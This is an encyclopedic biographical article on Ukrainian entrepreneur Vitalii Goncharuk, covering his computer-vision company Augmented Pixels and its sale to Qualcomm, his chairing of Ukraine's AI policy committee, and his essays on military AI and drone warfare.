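# Vitalii Goncharuk: founder of Augmented Pixels, chair of Ukraine's AI committee and writer on defence AI

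## Who is Vitalii Goncharuk, and what did Augmented Pixels make?

Vitalii Goncharuk is an entrepreneur from Odesa, in southern Ukraine, whose main business has been software that lets machines navigate using cameras. He founded the computer-vision company Augmented Pixels, sold it to the American chipmaker Qualcomm in January 2022, and now runs A19Lab, which develops autonomous systems for drones and robots. He also chaired the expert committee that advised Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation on AI, and he writes on defence technology for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think-tank. CEPA's author page, *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, describes him as an American entrepreneur of Ukrainian origin.

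English-language sources spell his first name Vitalii, Vitaliy or Vitaly. His surname, transliterated from Ukrainian, would be Honcharuk, so he can be confused with Oleksiy Honcharuk, a different person who was Ukraine's prime minister from August 2019 to March 2020. The confusion is more likely because the ministry set up Goncharuk's committee in December 2019, during Honcharuk's term.

### Education and first jobs

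Most of what is on record about Goncharuk's early years comes from him. In *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, a first-person profile on the mentoring site Mentory, he lists mathematics at the Richelieu Lyceum in Odesa from 1997 to 2001, applied mathematics at Odesa National University from 2001 to 2003, which he marks as "dropped", and a bachelor's degree in business administration at the same university from 2004 to 2006. By his own account he has no degree in applied mathematics, but shorter biographies tend to merge the two university courses, which can suggest that he does. He also lists the Owner/President Management programme at Harvard Business School, a course for people who run their own companies, from January 2023 to January 2025. It is executive education and does not lead to an MBA, although They Got Acquired, a site about founders who have sold their businesses, described it as one.

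His first known job was on IM+, a phone app that combined several messaging networks, such as MSN and Yahoo. The more flattering account describes him as lead developer from 2000 and puts the app's peak at over 50 million users. Zonebourse's business database entry, *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, instead lists him as a project manager from 2002 to 2004 at SHAPE GmbH, the Stuttgart company behind IM+. Goncharuk was born in 1983, so he turned 17 in 2000, when by his own dates he was still at the lyceum. He may well have been programming for money by then, but the later dates seem more reliable. If the user figure is right, the peak probably came with the spread of smartphones, years after he had left.

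### Finding a position without GPS

Augmented Pixels' central technology was simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), software that lets a device build a map of its surroundings from sensor data while working out its own position in that map. This is difficult because the software needs a map to locate the device, but must estimate where the camera was before it can add an image to the map.

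A warehouse robot that has a camera but no map can't rely on GPS, because satellite signals are too weak to pass reliably through the roof. Its software picks out points in the first camera image that will be easy to find again, such as the corner of a shelf or the edge of a label. After the robot rolls forward, the software looks for the same points in a second image. Near points shift more between the two images than far ones, and the software uses these shifts to calculate how the camera moved and turned, and where each point lies in space. Those points are the beginning of the map. The software then matches each further image against the stored points to work out the robot's position, and adds any new points to the map.

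Small errors add up, so after a long trip through the aisles the estimated position may be a metre out. The software corrects this with a step engineers call closing the loop. When the robot returns to a place it has already been, such as the loading dock, the software matches the new images to the old points, measures the gap between the estimated position and the true one, and spreads the correction back along the route.

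A single camera has a further weakness: a small shelf close by and a large shelf far away can look identical, so the software recovers the shape of the warehouse without its size. Two cameras side by side solve this. The distance to a point is

Z = fB / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras, and d the number of pixels by which the point's position differs between the two images. Suppose f is 700 and the cameras sit 10 centimetres apart. A shelf corner with a difference of 14 pixels is then 5 metres away, and one with a difference of 7 pixels is 10 metres away. An error of one pixel shifts the nearer corner by 30 to 40 centimetres and the farther one by more than a metre, which is why such systems work best at short range.

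Many devices add a motion sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation many times between images. Qualcomm, which later bought Augmented Pixels, described this combination for headsets in a slide deck, *On-device motion tracking for immersive VR*. According to the deck, tracking starts faster and works better in quick turns with two cameras than with one, and the screen must reflect a head movement within 20 milliseconds.

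GPS-denied navigation is the broader task of finding one's way where satellite positioning is absent or jammed. SLAM alone gives a position relative to the starting point, which is enough for a robot to return to its charger. A drone that has to reach a given spot on the earth also needs other information, such as a map or a set of images made beforehand to compare with its camera view. Augmented Pixels worked first on SLAM and later on maps.

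### When did the company begin?

Sources date the founding of Augmented Pixels to 2010, 2011 or 2013. The company wrote "Founded in 2010" in a press release, *Developer of Augmented and Virtual Reality Solutions for Enterprise and Business* (2015). An account of its first investment, EmergingMarkets.me's *AVentures Capital invests in Ukrainian developer of technology for Google Glasses*, also gives 2010 and adds that the business started under the brand AR23D Studio. An interview-based profile, Ukraine Digital News' *The Current Wave*, and a short biography, Rebellion Research's *Ai in Ukraine* (2021), give 2011. By 2021 the company was giving 2013 in its own announcements, including one published by The Odessa Journal as *Augmented Pixels closes $ 2 million funding*. Goncharuk uses both 2011 and 2013 on his Mentory page, which lists him as chief executive and "Solo-Founder" from March 2011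 and as founder of "Augmented Pixels, Inc" in 2013.

The dates most likely mark different events. In bne IntelliNews' *Qualcomm acquires Ukraine-born Augmented Pixels to beef up AR/VR development capacities* (2022), Yevgen Sysoyev, co-founder of the venture fund AVentures Capital, recalled that the company had just three engineers when his fund invested, and that the fund helped set up a legal entity. AVentures invested in February 2013, so 2013 would be the year of incorporation and 2010 the year the studio began work. The meaning of 2011 is less clear. It may be when Goncharuk started running the studio as his main job, but that is a guess.

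Some details in these accounts are wrong. Rebellion Research wrote that the company was in Palo Alto in 2011, when it was still in Odesa. Ukraine Digital News linked the company's change of name to its move to California in 2015, but SiliconANGLE's *AVentures Capital Backs Startup Augmented Pixels for AR Applications* (2013) already used the new name and gave AR23D as the former one. The announcements of 2013 and 2015 call Goncharuk a "co-founder" without naming a partner, while later ones call him the founder.

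### From virtual furniture to maps

The studio first worked in augmented reality, software that lays computer-made objects over a live view of the real world. In 2012 it released an iPhone game, *Bugs Mayhem*, which came third in a readers' poll on the site Augmented Planet. According to SiliconANGLE, the studio's main product a year later was GlorAR, a browser that let architects show clients a 3D model of an unbuilt house. The company sold licences as well as its own apps, and Goncharuk aimed for a tenth of the world market in its segment of mobile augmented reality.

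By March 2015 the company's products were mainly for property and retail. They included IntuitHouse, a catalogue of building projects for developers and architects, and ShowInRoom, which let shoppers try out virtual furniture in their own flats. National Geographic was the best-known customer. The release doesn't mention robots or drones, but the technology was closely related. To keep a virtual sofa still on a real floor, software has to track the camera's movement, and the company was already advertising tracking with "no jittering". A robot needs much the same calculation to steer.

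The new direction was public by June 2017, when LG Electronics announced a camera module that used the company's SLAM. The module held a stereo camera, an infrared unit and a processor, according to VentureBeat's *LG uses Augmented Pixels sensor for better robot navigation and VR tracking*. The navigation software ran inside the module, so makers of home robots or augmented-reality glasses did not have to find computing power for it elsewhere in the device. Goncharuk said that his systems worked with any hardware but that clients wanted software and hardware together. He also called his SLAM the fastest proprietary version on the market. That claim came without test results, and LG's decision to build a product on the software is better evidence that it worked.

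In 2019 the company switched focus again, from SLAM on a single device to maps that many devices could share. A phone or robot would send what its camera saw to a server, which would match it against a stored 3D map and return a position. The company justified the switch by citing the size of the mapping market, which it put at more than $60 billion. It launched two products based on this approach, one in 2020 and one in 2021, according to The Odessa Journal's *Qualcomm buys Ukrainian startup Augmented Pixels*.

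CorpMap.AI, the company's 2020 product, was for businesses that run large buildings. It guided staff indoors with directions on a phone's camera view and attached maintenance requests to the exact location of the fault. GlobalMap.AI, a year later, was an attempt to crowdsource a map of the world. Volunteers called Global Mappers would film places indoors and out for cash or "GlobalMap Coins", and corporations could then use the maps. Goncharuk told They Got Acquired that an "immature market" had been one of his biggest obstacles, which seems a fair description of the market for both products. Qualcomm bought the company at most about a year after GlobalMap.AI appeared, too soon to judge whether enough people would have filmed enough places.

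If each app keeps its own map, a virtual sign that one user leaves on a street corner is invisible to someone using a different app. No company can solve this problem alone, and an industry group called Open AR Cloud formed to address it, launching in Munich in October 2018. According to GamesBeat's *Open AR Cloud Organization launching effort to connect all augmented apps*, the group aimed to link separate games and services into one shared platform. AWE's *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, a speaker page from the trade fair that hosted the launch, lists Goncharuk as a founding member.

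Goncharuk started the Eastern European Conference on Computer Vision in Odesa. Attendance was free but by invitation, and limited to people who worked in the field. Computer Vision News' *EECVC* (2016) announced a meeting for 9 July 2016, and The Odessa Journal's *Eastern European Conference on Computer Vision* (2020) reported that the organisers were preparing the fifth, online. An annual event with a fifth edition in 2020 began in 2016, so biographies that say he founded it in 2011, together with the company, are probably mistaken. The third edition drew 275 participants from 11 countries, according to UkraiNet's *UKRAINE, Odesa*.

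### Investors and customers

AVentures Capital, a Ukrainian fund, made the first outside investment in Augmented Pixels, taking 25% of the company on 15 February 2013 after six months of negotiation. It did not disclose the amount, saying only that its deals usually ranged from $300,000 to $3 million. A later notice, Global Private Capital Association's *AVentures Capital Participates in a Series A Financing Round for Augmented Pixels*, estimated the investment at $1 million, which would value the whole company at about $4 million at the time. According to the same notice, AVentures invested again, this time with Torben Majgaard, founder of the outsourcing firm Ciklum.

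In March 2015 The Hive, a Palo Alto studio that funds and incubates data companies, led a $1 million seed round for Augmented Pixels, which announced that it would move its headquarters to Palo Alto. Goncharuk told Ukraine Digital News that the company was moving because he wanted a global business, which he thought possible only from places like the Bay Area, New York or London, and because he wanted to protect it from "the turbulence in Eastern Europe" after the upheaval of 2013–14. Development stayed in Ukraine. In November 2015 he told the Ukrainian technology site AIN.UA that he had no aim of becoming a "unicorn", a startup worth over $1 billion, and that he was simply doing business.

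The next large Ukrainian backer was the investment group ICU, in July 2020. ICU invested through a convertible note, a loan that later turns into shares, and Goncharuk planned to use the money to hire 15 to 20 people in Kyiv and Odesa, he said in AIN.UA's *Ukrainian Augmented Pixels raises investment from ICU* (2020). In The Odessa Journal's *ICU invest in Augmented Pixels*, he said that other companies were dismissing good programmers in the pandemic and that he had decided to push ahead. The company had by then raised about $5 million. A further $2 million in February 2021 brought the total to $7 million, the figure that most later reports repeat. The company counted that sum from 2015, so it may not include the first AVentures money.

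Augmented Pixels often named LG, Intel and Qualcomm as its "clients and partners", a phrase that doesn't make clear how much of its work each of them paid for.

### The sale to Qualcomm

Goncharuk told They Got Acquired that Qualcomm had been a client since 2014, and that Augmented Pixels' core technology had become "very important to them" by the time Qualcomm approached him about buying the company. He had not been looking for a buyer. He did not use a broker or investment bank, perhaps because he already had experience with such deals. His LinkedIn page lists a past job as finance chief at a company of 5,000 people, where he supported ten mergers and acquisitions.

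News of the deal came out in mid-January 2022. Qualcomm was building up its business in extended reality, which covers virtual and augmented reality. One Ukrainian investor suggested to AIN.UA's *US giant Qualcomm acquires Ukrainian Augmented Pixels* (2022) that Qualcomm might have wanted the team more than the products. This is plausible, because Goncharuk went to the extended-reality division and the mapping products had barely started. Daryna Antoniuk reported in the Kyiv Independent that Augmented Pixels had up to 80 staff in Ukraine, while They Got Acquired gives a total of more than 50.

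Neither side disclosed the price. Forbes Ukraine had valued the company at $20–40 million in 2021, before the sale. AIN.UA's unnamed sources thought the price was most likely between $20 million and $30 million, and $50 million at most. The rough agreement between these estimates is weak confirmation, since the sources may have had the Forbes range in mind. Goncharuk later told They Got Acquired that the price was "high 8 figures", which usually means well over $50 million. He is the only party to the deal on record with a figure, but he has the most reason to prefer a large one and has published nothing to support it. The evidence supports no estimate more precise than tens of millions of dollars. AVentures, by then the second-largest investor, said only that it had "made good money on exit".

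Goncharuk's title at Qualcomm also varies between sources. Antoniuk found "Director of Engineering" on his LinkedIn page in the week of the sale, but on Mentory he calls himself a director for "XR / Spaces". Spaces is Qualcomm's platform for developers of augmented-reality apps. He dates the job there from January to September 2022, while in other biographies it lasts a year or continues into 2023. Russia's full-scale invasion began less than six weeks after the sale became public, and from October 2022 he lists himself as an investor in defence startups.

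## What did he do as chair of Ukraine's AI committee?

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation created the Expert Committee on AI Development by an order of 21 December 2019, and Goncharuk was its first chair. The committee could only advise. Its drafts became policy if the ministry took them up and the Cabinet of Ministers approved them.

By his own account, the role was unpaid and he held it while running Augmented Pixels. He described the work in early 2021 in *How to develop an AI Government Strategy for Emerging Country (Ukraine)*, a post on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion site for digital policy. He wrote that he and a group of colleagues had proposed the committee because they feared AI would otherwise be left to people with "no experience, no vision and no understanding of AI". He chose the core team for their current practical experience in AI and their international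 track records. These criteria favoured engineers and founders, and few privacy or civil rights lawyers would have met them.

The committee worked mostly on a national AI policy, but also on education. On 25 June 2020, it and the education ministry presented a plan for university AI research laboratories funded partly by business, according to *Лабораторії з досліджень у сфері штучного інтелекту*, a notice from UkrINTEI, a state institute for scientific information. The Ukrainian Catholic University already had such a laboratory. The organisers promised a standard set of contracts so that foreign companies could start working with other universities more quickly.

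### The AI Concept of 2020

The committee's main product was the Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine (the AI Concept), a government paper that set aims and priorities up to 2030. The Cabinet approved it on 2 December 2020 as order 1556. The work took ten months, though Goncharuk had expected it to take two years or to fail because someone blocked it.

He credited the speed to his team and to secrecy. In his post on Futurium, he advised other countries to keep the first stage "as secret as possible", because officials would otherwise tie the authors up in meetings. Once the draft was ready, he wanted as much publicity as possible, so that those officials would have to argue in public. He wrote that 30 internal experts, 200 external experts and more than 30 government bodies eventually reviewed the text.

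The ministry published the draft on 21 May 2020, according to the law firm CMS's *AI Strategies in Ukraine*. By then the drafters had discussed it with 100 people from the industry, as UkrINTEI (2020) reported. The drawback was that rights organisations outside that group first saw a finished text, so they had little choice but to respond as critics.

The May draft covered privacy (including a planned code of ethics for the use of AI), cybersecurity and defence. The ministry hoped Ukraine would enter the world's top ten for AI development, but the country ranked 57th in the Government AI Readiness Index for 2020, according to UkrINTEI's *Концепція розвитку сфери штучного інтелекту в Україні*.

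The approved Concept was meant to give the state a coordinated AI policy and a legal and ethical framework for AI, both of which it lacked. An official summary in the OECD's database of AI policies, *Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists support for research, safe adoption in government and business, new educational programmes, and an oversight system to keep AI use ethical and transparent.

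Goncharuk presented the plan to foreign readers in *Ukraine's roadmap to an artificial intelligence future* (2021), an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think-tank. He wrote that most Ukrainian AI experts saw the greatest potential in education and defence. The pandemic had pushed pupils into distance learning, and Ukraine was then among the world's twelve largest arms exporters. He expected virtually all weapons systems to contain some AI by 2030, so a country that fell behind would lose its customers. He also named farming as a field with potential, and argued that Ukraine's technology sector had to move beyond outsourcing, its main source of growth in the previous decade.

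Rubryka's *Government approves Concept for Development of Artificial Intelligence by 2030* (2020) gives the cost of priority measures for 2021–23 as 14.39 million hryvnias, about half a million dollars at the time. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence development plan until 2030* (2020), the Cabinet approved the concept on condition that the ministry revise it, and gave the ministry three months to write a plan to implement it.

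Goncharuk wanted to avoid a paper of "useless declarations" by concentrating on training people and on a few fields in which Ukraine could lead. But when the Verkhovna Rada Research Service, which works for Ukraine's parliament, sorted national AI strategies into groups, it put Ukraine's with those of Austria and Spain, which it considered formal documents with basic goals. It placed countries such as Lithuania and Malta in another group, whose goals it considered pragmatic and suited to their real needs.

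### What he concluded from the war

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the committee stopped making policy. Some members went to the front, and others volunteered or advised the army on technology. Goncharuk then published a second essay on Futurium, *The War in Ukraine and AI Regulation*, in which he reviewed how the Concept was made and drew lessons for other countries.

He wrote that a year of public discussion had changed the document significantly, because the participating organisations mainly defended human rights, privacy and ethics rather than security. The public part lasted just over six months, so he was probably also counting the earlier consultations. He called rights and privacy "the #1 priority", but complained that the debate included many experts on them and very few people who knew how AI works. Some critics had accused him of inhumanity, or of wanting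 to put chips in people.

His main regret, he later wrote, was that the committee took many things out of the sections on defence and cybersecurity because it wanted a document nobody would complain about. He had good reason to want those passages in 2020, since Ukraine had already been fighting Russian-led forces in the east for six years. But he doesn't say what they contained, and it is hard to see how they could have made much difference to the war. The Concept came with very little money, and by his own account private companies and volunteers did most of the work on military AI after the invasion. The passages might have helped officials who wanted to spend on such systems before 2022 and needed a government paper to cite, but that is a smaller benefit than the essay implies.

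His remedy was to write the policy in two versions, one for peacetime and one for wartime, which would have let the committee keep its defence plans in "Plan B" without watering them down. Human rights law already works somewhat like this. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights in a war, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it never lets a state suspend the ban on torture. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. So a defender of civil rights could accept a separate wartime policy, provided it was clear who could activate it, which limits would remain and when it would end. Goncharuk leaves these points open. They matter in practice because Ukraine has been under martial law since February 2022, so a wartime version would by now have been the normal one for more than four years.

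In the essay's most controversial argument, about privacy, Goncharuk wrote that small and medium-sized countries can't afford to build state AI systems ahead of a crisis, so in a crisis they depend on private companies and activists who work fast. In Ukraine, many of these people ignored privacy requirements "because the goal was to survive", and he argued that the army might have done worse if they had followed the law strictly. He concluded that small countries should not "blindly copy" the legislation of large ones, and should plan special regimes for emergencies.

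This is a good case for an emergency exemption, but a much weaker one for lighter privacy law in general. It is also not obvious that size is what matters, since Estonia, with 1.3 million people, applies the same EU data-protection rules as Germany and is known for its digital government. Privacy can also be a matter of security in a war. If volunteers build an app for people in occupied towns to report Russian troop movements, a leak of its user list could get those people killed. Goncharuk saw part of the problem. He wrote that a special regime must settle what happens to personal data after the war, but he did not propose an answer.

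It is also debatable how much Ukraine's survival depended on AI. Goncharuk called the ability to build such systems quickly "the key to survival". CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a later study from another Washington think-tank, found that the army was using AI experimentally and overwhelmingly in supporting roles. Such roles can still matter a lot, for instance if software finds a target in drone footage sooner than an analyst would. But the finding makes it harder to claim that stricter privacy rules would have endangered the country's survival.

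Finally, he argued that debates on rights should take account of competitiveness, because the West must not lose to China and Russia in AI. He had found that this point moved opponents "from dogmatism to the search for a compromise". Regulation does have drawbacks, and European governments now take them more seriously. The EU has put off its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027, as Ekonomichna Pravda reported in *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують*. But Ukraine's experience is poor evidence of those drawbacks, because Ukraine had no AI law when the invasion began. Goncharuk himself had written in 2021 that the industry had grown without significant state support, and that many people thought it had benefited from the government's absence. Ukrainian engineers built their wartime systems with hardly any AI regulation, so their success doesn't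 show how they would have fared under a well-made law.

The people he was arguing with had practical concerns. A government that uses AI to decide who gets a benefit, or whom the police should stop, can harm people who never find out why. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Ukraine's public sector, warns of skewed data, decisions that nobody can explain, and officials who trust a system too much to check it. Engineers are needed to find such faults, but lawyers and voters should also help decide whether the state may use a system at all and how citizens can appeal. Goncharuk was right that people who write rules for AI need to understand it, but his own core team understood AI and lacked expertise in writing rules.

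### The charge that some opponents were Russian agents

In the same essay Goncharuk alleged that unqualified people had tried to push their way into the process and had used ethics and human rights as grounds for delay. He wrote that a law firm from Russia had even offered to write a concept. After the invasion, he said, many of these people took openly pro-Russian positions, and "now we can clearly say that these were russian agents". He also wrote that some of his public opponents had apologised to him in private and told him they had been paid to object.

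He gives no evidence and names no one, so nobody can answer the charge, and it casts suspicion on every critic who raised human rights in 2020, including the sincere ones. Russia has run influence operations in Ukraine for years, so he may have been right about some of them. But a person can hold pro-Russian views without working for the Russian state, and a law firm that sends an offer under its own name is not acting covertly.

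His earlier account also casts doubt on the idea that a campaign did much damage. In early 2021 he blamed the old bureaucracy and what he called "cargo cult" institutions, which had AI in their names but no results. He advised excluding anyone who represented foreign interests but did not mention Russia. If opponents were trying to delay the Concept, they had little success, since he finished it in less than half the time he had expected.

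The essay ends by calling for "players with a conflict of interest" to be removed from making regulation. Read strictly, that would have included Goncharuk, who ran an AI company with offices in Ukraine while he led work on a policy to train more AI engineers there. There is no sign that he used the post to benefit the company. Most people who know a technology well earn their living from it, so a committee that excluded all of them would have had few members. The usual solution is for members to declare their interests, which would work for lawyers and activists too.

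### The Council of Europe and Oleksii Reznikov

According to a biographical note, Goncharuk held two other unpaid public roles in 2020–21. One was a seat on the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, set up CAHAI to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The terms of reference, *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), ran from September 2019 to December 2021 and placed the work under the Council's human rights programme. CAHAI's work led to a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which was adopted in May 2024 and which Ukraine has signed.

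During the dispute at home, Goncharuk was also working in CAHAI, a Council of Europe body whose purpose was to protect rights. His contribution there is unclear. CAHAI could not have taken up defence AI, the subject that later concerned him most, because the Council's founding statute excludes national defence.

He also advised Oleksii Reznikov, then a deputy prime minister responsible for the territories under Russian occupation. Reznikov became defence minister in November 2021. The note lists the advisory role as ending that year, so it is not evidence that Goncharuk advised him during the full-scale war.

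### The committee and Ukraine's AI policy since

Sources differ on when he stopped chairing the committee. The biographical note gives 2019–2022, and he signed his second Futurium essay as head "in 2020-2022". Some accounts give 2023 as the end of his term. The 2022 date has better support and fits the note's statement that he led the committee's working group on AI and security from 2022 to 2024.

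The current chair is Oleksii Molchanovskyi, director of innovation at the Ukrainian Catholic University, according to the *AI Committee* page of Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Tymofiy Mylovanov, president of the Kyiv School of Economics, is co-chair and leads a subgroup on regulation. Anyone can now apply to join, and the members include several lawyers who work on rights or personal data. One is Olha Petriv of the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, a Ukrainian civil society organisation, who wrote the report *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Use* (2025) with Spesyvtseva. Another is Gordiy Rumyantsev, who led the ministry's 2024 white paper on AI regulation, *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні*.

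The ministry chose to regulate in two steps, first with voluntary measures and later with a law. In the voluntary stage it opened a "sandbox", a programme in which companies can have their AI products checked against future rules. The programme received 90 applications in a year and audited 15 products, according to Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). Fourteen companies, among them Grammarly and MacPaw, formed an organisation for the ethical use of AI. In June 2026 the ministry announced that it was moving from self-regulation to a full AI law in line with the EU's. A working group of more than 100 people has begun preparing the bill.

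In March 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine published a draft strategy meant to replace the Concept, in *The Path to AI Development by 2030*. According to its explanatory note, the ministry would repeal order 1556 once the Cabinet approves the strategy. The draft's targets include 30,000 AI specialists, up from 6,100, and putting new military AI into use in under eight weeks, according to dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations*.

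On defence, the government has ended up close to Goncharuk's view. In a later version of the draft, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, the ministry makes defence the first stage of the plan, ahead of public services and the civilian economy, and intends to use the skills and computing power built up there for everything else. On regulation, he had warned small countries against copying the laws of large ones, but the ministry plans to bring Ukrainian law fully into line with the EU's AI Act between 2027 and 2030. Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership and would have to adopt the Act anyway, and common rules would make it easier for Ukrainian companies to sell in the EU.

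The public is still concerned about rights. The ministry cites a survey from September 2025 in which about 40% of Ukrainians expected AI to improve government, while many worried about surveillance, lost jobs and the use of AI in courts. Yet when the ministry formally consulted on the strategy in June 2026, only an association of telecoms operators sent comments, according to the ministry's report, *Звіт про результати публічного громадського обговорення проекту розпорядження Кабінету Міністрів України* (2026). On 20 August the new digital minister told a parliamentary committee that her team was still working on the strategy, according to the Verkhovna Rada's transcript.

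## What has he written about AI in the war?

By his own account, Goncharuk led the AI committee's working group on security and defence from 2022 to 2024. In August 2023 the group's 15 members advised the state and private investors on where to invest over the next one to three years. An unofficial English translation of their advice is titled *Regarding critical development priorities technologies of artificial intelligence* (2023). Goncharuk published two studies of military AI in Ukraine in 2024, and in an August 2025 article he warned Western countries against copying Ukraine's way of developing weapons.

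### The recommendations of 2023

The working group thought Ukraine had critical problems with software and data exchange as well as hardware. An army at war collects huge amounts of satellite images, sensor readings and intelligence reports, and AI could process them faster and warn of threats. Drones also needed AI to act on their own and adapt when a mission changed. Russia had announced more than $1 billion of investment in AI, and the group warned that without similar sums and good management, Ukraine would find it very difficult to compete within two or three years.

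The first item on the list was AI for Ukrainian-made drones and robots, including navigation without GPS, coordination between machines and recognition of enemy equipment. The group also wanted AI to detect disinformation, forecast repairs and supplies, find mines and protect military networks. It asked the government to simplify the import of components and testing at the front, and to give developers easier access to battlefield data. The list has about forty items and gives no costs, so a ministry with little money would still have had to decide what to do first.

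GPS-free navigation deserved its place near the top of the list. In electronic warfare, each side jams or fakes the radio and satellite signals the other's weapons depend on. A jammed drone can lose its pilot's commands or its satellite position, but one that navigates by camera can still keep to its route. The list omits a simpler solution, though. In 2024 Russia fielded drones connected to their pilots by long optical fibres, which radio jamming doesn't affect.

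The document names the group's members but not their employers. One member, Serhiy Kuprienko, is probably the chief executive of Swarmer, which makes software for groups of drones, and the group wanted investors to fund "coordination", among other things. Goncharuk wanted to exclude people with a conflict of interest from taking part in regulation. This list is investment advice rather than regulation, but its readers would also have benefited from knowing who stood to gain.

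The government has since opened up battlefield data, as the group wanted, though nothing on record links that decision to the group's advice. Foreign partners now use the data to train their models, according to The Insider.

### Two studies of military AI

Goncharuk's longest work on AI in the war is *Survival of the Smartest?* (2024), the chapter on Ukraine in *The Very Long Game* (2024), a Springer book with case studies of military AI in 25 countries. The Defense AI Observatory, a research group in Hamburg, also published the chapter as a separate study.

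Many of the systems he describes help soldiers understand what is happening, and only a few help aim weapons. Delta, a digital battlefield map, combines reports from soldiers, drones and sensors. Intelligence officers use it to identify enemy equipment. Zvook detects cruise missiles and drones by their sound. The American company Primer adapted its speech-to-text software to intercepted Russian radio messages, which saved Ukrainian analysts many hours of listening. He writes that the state still focused on conventional weapons in 2022 but began to support military AI more systematically in 2023, and that the time to certify a drone fell from about a year to one or two months.

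He relies mainly on official documents, press reports and companies' descriptions of their own products, so the chapter is a better guide to what existed than to how well it worked. He draws on the recommendations of his own working group to describe Ukraine's priorities. He cites a committee that could only advise as the source for his statement that Ukraine "is increasingly focusing" on fully autonomous systems, among other aims.

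In the chapter, Goncharuk thinks it is hard in a war to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who makes the final decision to attack. Only two to five seconds pass between identifying a target and attacking it, so the operator's approval may become a formality. Remote control makes a drone more expensive, and jamming can cut the connection. After a mission, no one can reliably tell whether a pilot or software was flying, so a country that follows the rule can't be sure that its enemy does.

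These difficulties are real, but they don't all lead to fully autonomous weapons. A pilot can still choose the target from a distance and let software fly the last stretch, where jamming would otherwise break the link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian modules that do this, each a small chip with software and sometimes a camera. They can lock on to a target 2 kilometres away, according to a summary of the study by Low (2025). The problem of checking weakens the case for a treaty, but a country can set rules for its own army whether or not it can inspect the enemy's.

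The shortage of time is harder to overcome. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* raises the same worry, that humans keep control in name only when there are more targets than an operator can review. It treats this as the loss of a safeguard, whereas Goncharuk sees it as a reason to rethink the principle of human control.

He also writes that fully autonomous weapons would be more precise than traditional artillery, citing a 2020 work of his own. Artillery is an easy standard to beat, and the advantage is much less clear over the relevant alternative, a drone whose pilot has picked the target. Perrin de Brichambaut (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European land forces, points out that to match a human, software would have to assess what a target is doing and intends, as well as recognise it. This matters when, for example, a soldier is trying to surrender.

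The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian institute, published Goncharuk's second study, *Russia's War in Ukraine: Artificial Intelligence in Defence of Ukraine*, on 27 September 2024. Perrin de Brichambaut cites it on Russia's investment in AI for drones and on Ukraine's need to match that investment while adapting its own drones to experience at the front. In *A Lesson in AI from Ukraine*, Gardner (2025) quotes ICDS as calling AI solutions "no longer optional for Ukraine", a line that may come from the same paper. According to figures in Goncharuk's chapter, Ukraine's military spending in 2022 was about half of Russia's, so equal spending on AI would take roughly twice the share of Ukraine's military budget.

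In the chapter he expected autonomous robots might come into mass use in 2025 or 2026. 2025 was too early, as the title of Stepanenko's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) suggests. Kateryna Bondar, who studied Ukraine's military AI for CSIS, told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". In June 2026 pilots still flew most drones, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. By October, however, dozens of Ukrainian units were using one Ukrainian developer's autonomous drone, NPR reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). His forecast now looks perhaps a year or two early, but right about the move towards autonomy.

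### The case against copying Ukraine

In August 2025 Goncharuk published *Ukraine Isn’t the Model for Winning the Innovation War* on War on the Rocks, an American site for national-security specialists. He argued that Ukraine's system of startups and cheap drones, which Western observers had praised for years, had grown out of an emergency and would serve the West badly in a long contest with China or Russia.

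His account begins in February 2022, when state purchasing collapsed. In the first week of fighting he bought helmets and vehicles for friends. In the second week he bought underwear and socks for a battalion near Kyiv and sent them by commercial post to the nearest branch outside occupied territory. The state then let military units buy what they needed directly, and charities and private donors also bought for them. These buyers were steadier customers than the state, so drone companies could grow by selling to them and reinvesting the money.

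He writes that by 2025 the same freedom had caused new problems. Units bought equipment with little oversight, and corruption spread down to them. Thousands of companies made drones, parts and software, but most were "assembly workshops" without the engineers to develop anything complex. They produced a "zoo" of products that often didn't work together and nobody could scale up. Goncharuk likens the boom to China's Great Leap Forward, when the Communist Party had citizens smelt steel in backyard furnaces. He also recalls that in 2024 the Ministry of Digital Transformation proposed that people assemble drones at home, but dropped the idea after criticism.

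He knows the 2022 purchasing crisis first-hand, and that part of the article is convincing. He gives no example or estimate of corruption in the units, so readers can't tell whether it was worse than under the old state system, which he also describes as corrupt. The comparison with the Great Leap Forward is unfair, because much of the steel from backyard furnaces was useless, while even a crude drone can destroy a vehicle.

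### What a missed target costs

FPV drones are small drones that a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Goncharuk writes that by 2025 only 20 to 40 percent of them reached their targets, mainly because of Russian electronic warfare. Destroying a tank therefore cost far more than the advertised drone price of $500.

The average cost of a destroyed target is

C = c / (h × k)

where c is the price of one drone, h the share of drones that reach the target, and k the share of those hits that destroy it. For illustration, take a price of $500 and suppose that one hit in four destroys a tank. If every drone arrived, the army would need four drones per tank, or $2,000. At a hit rate of 40 percent it needs ten drones and $5,000, and at 20 percent it needs 20 drones and $10,000.

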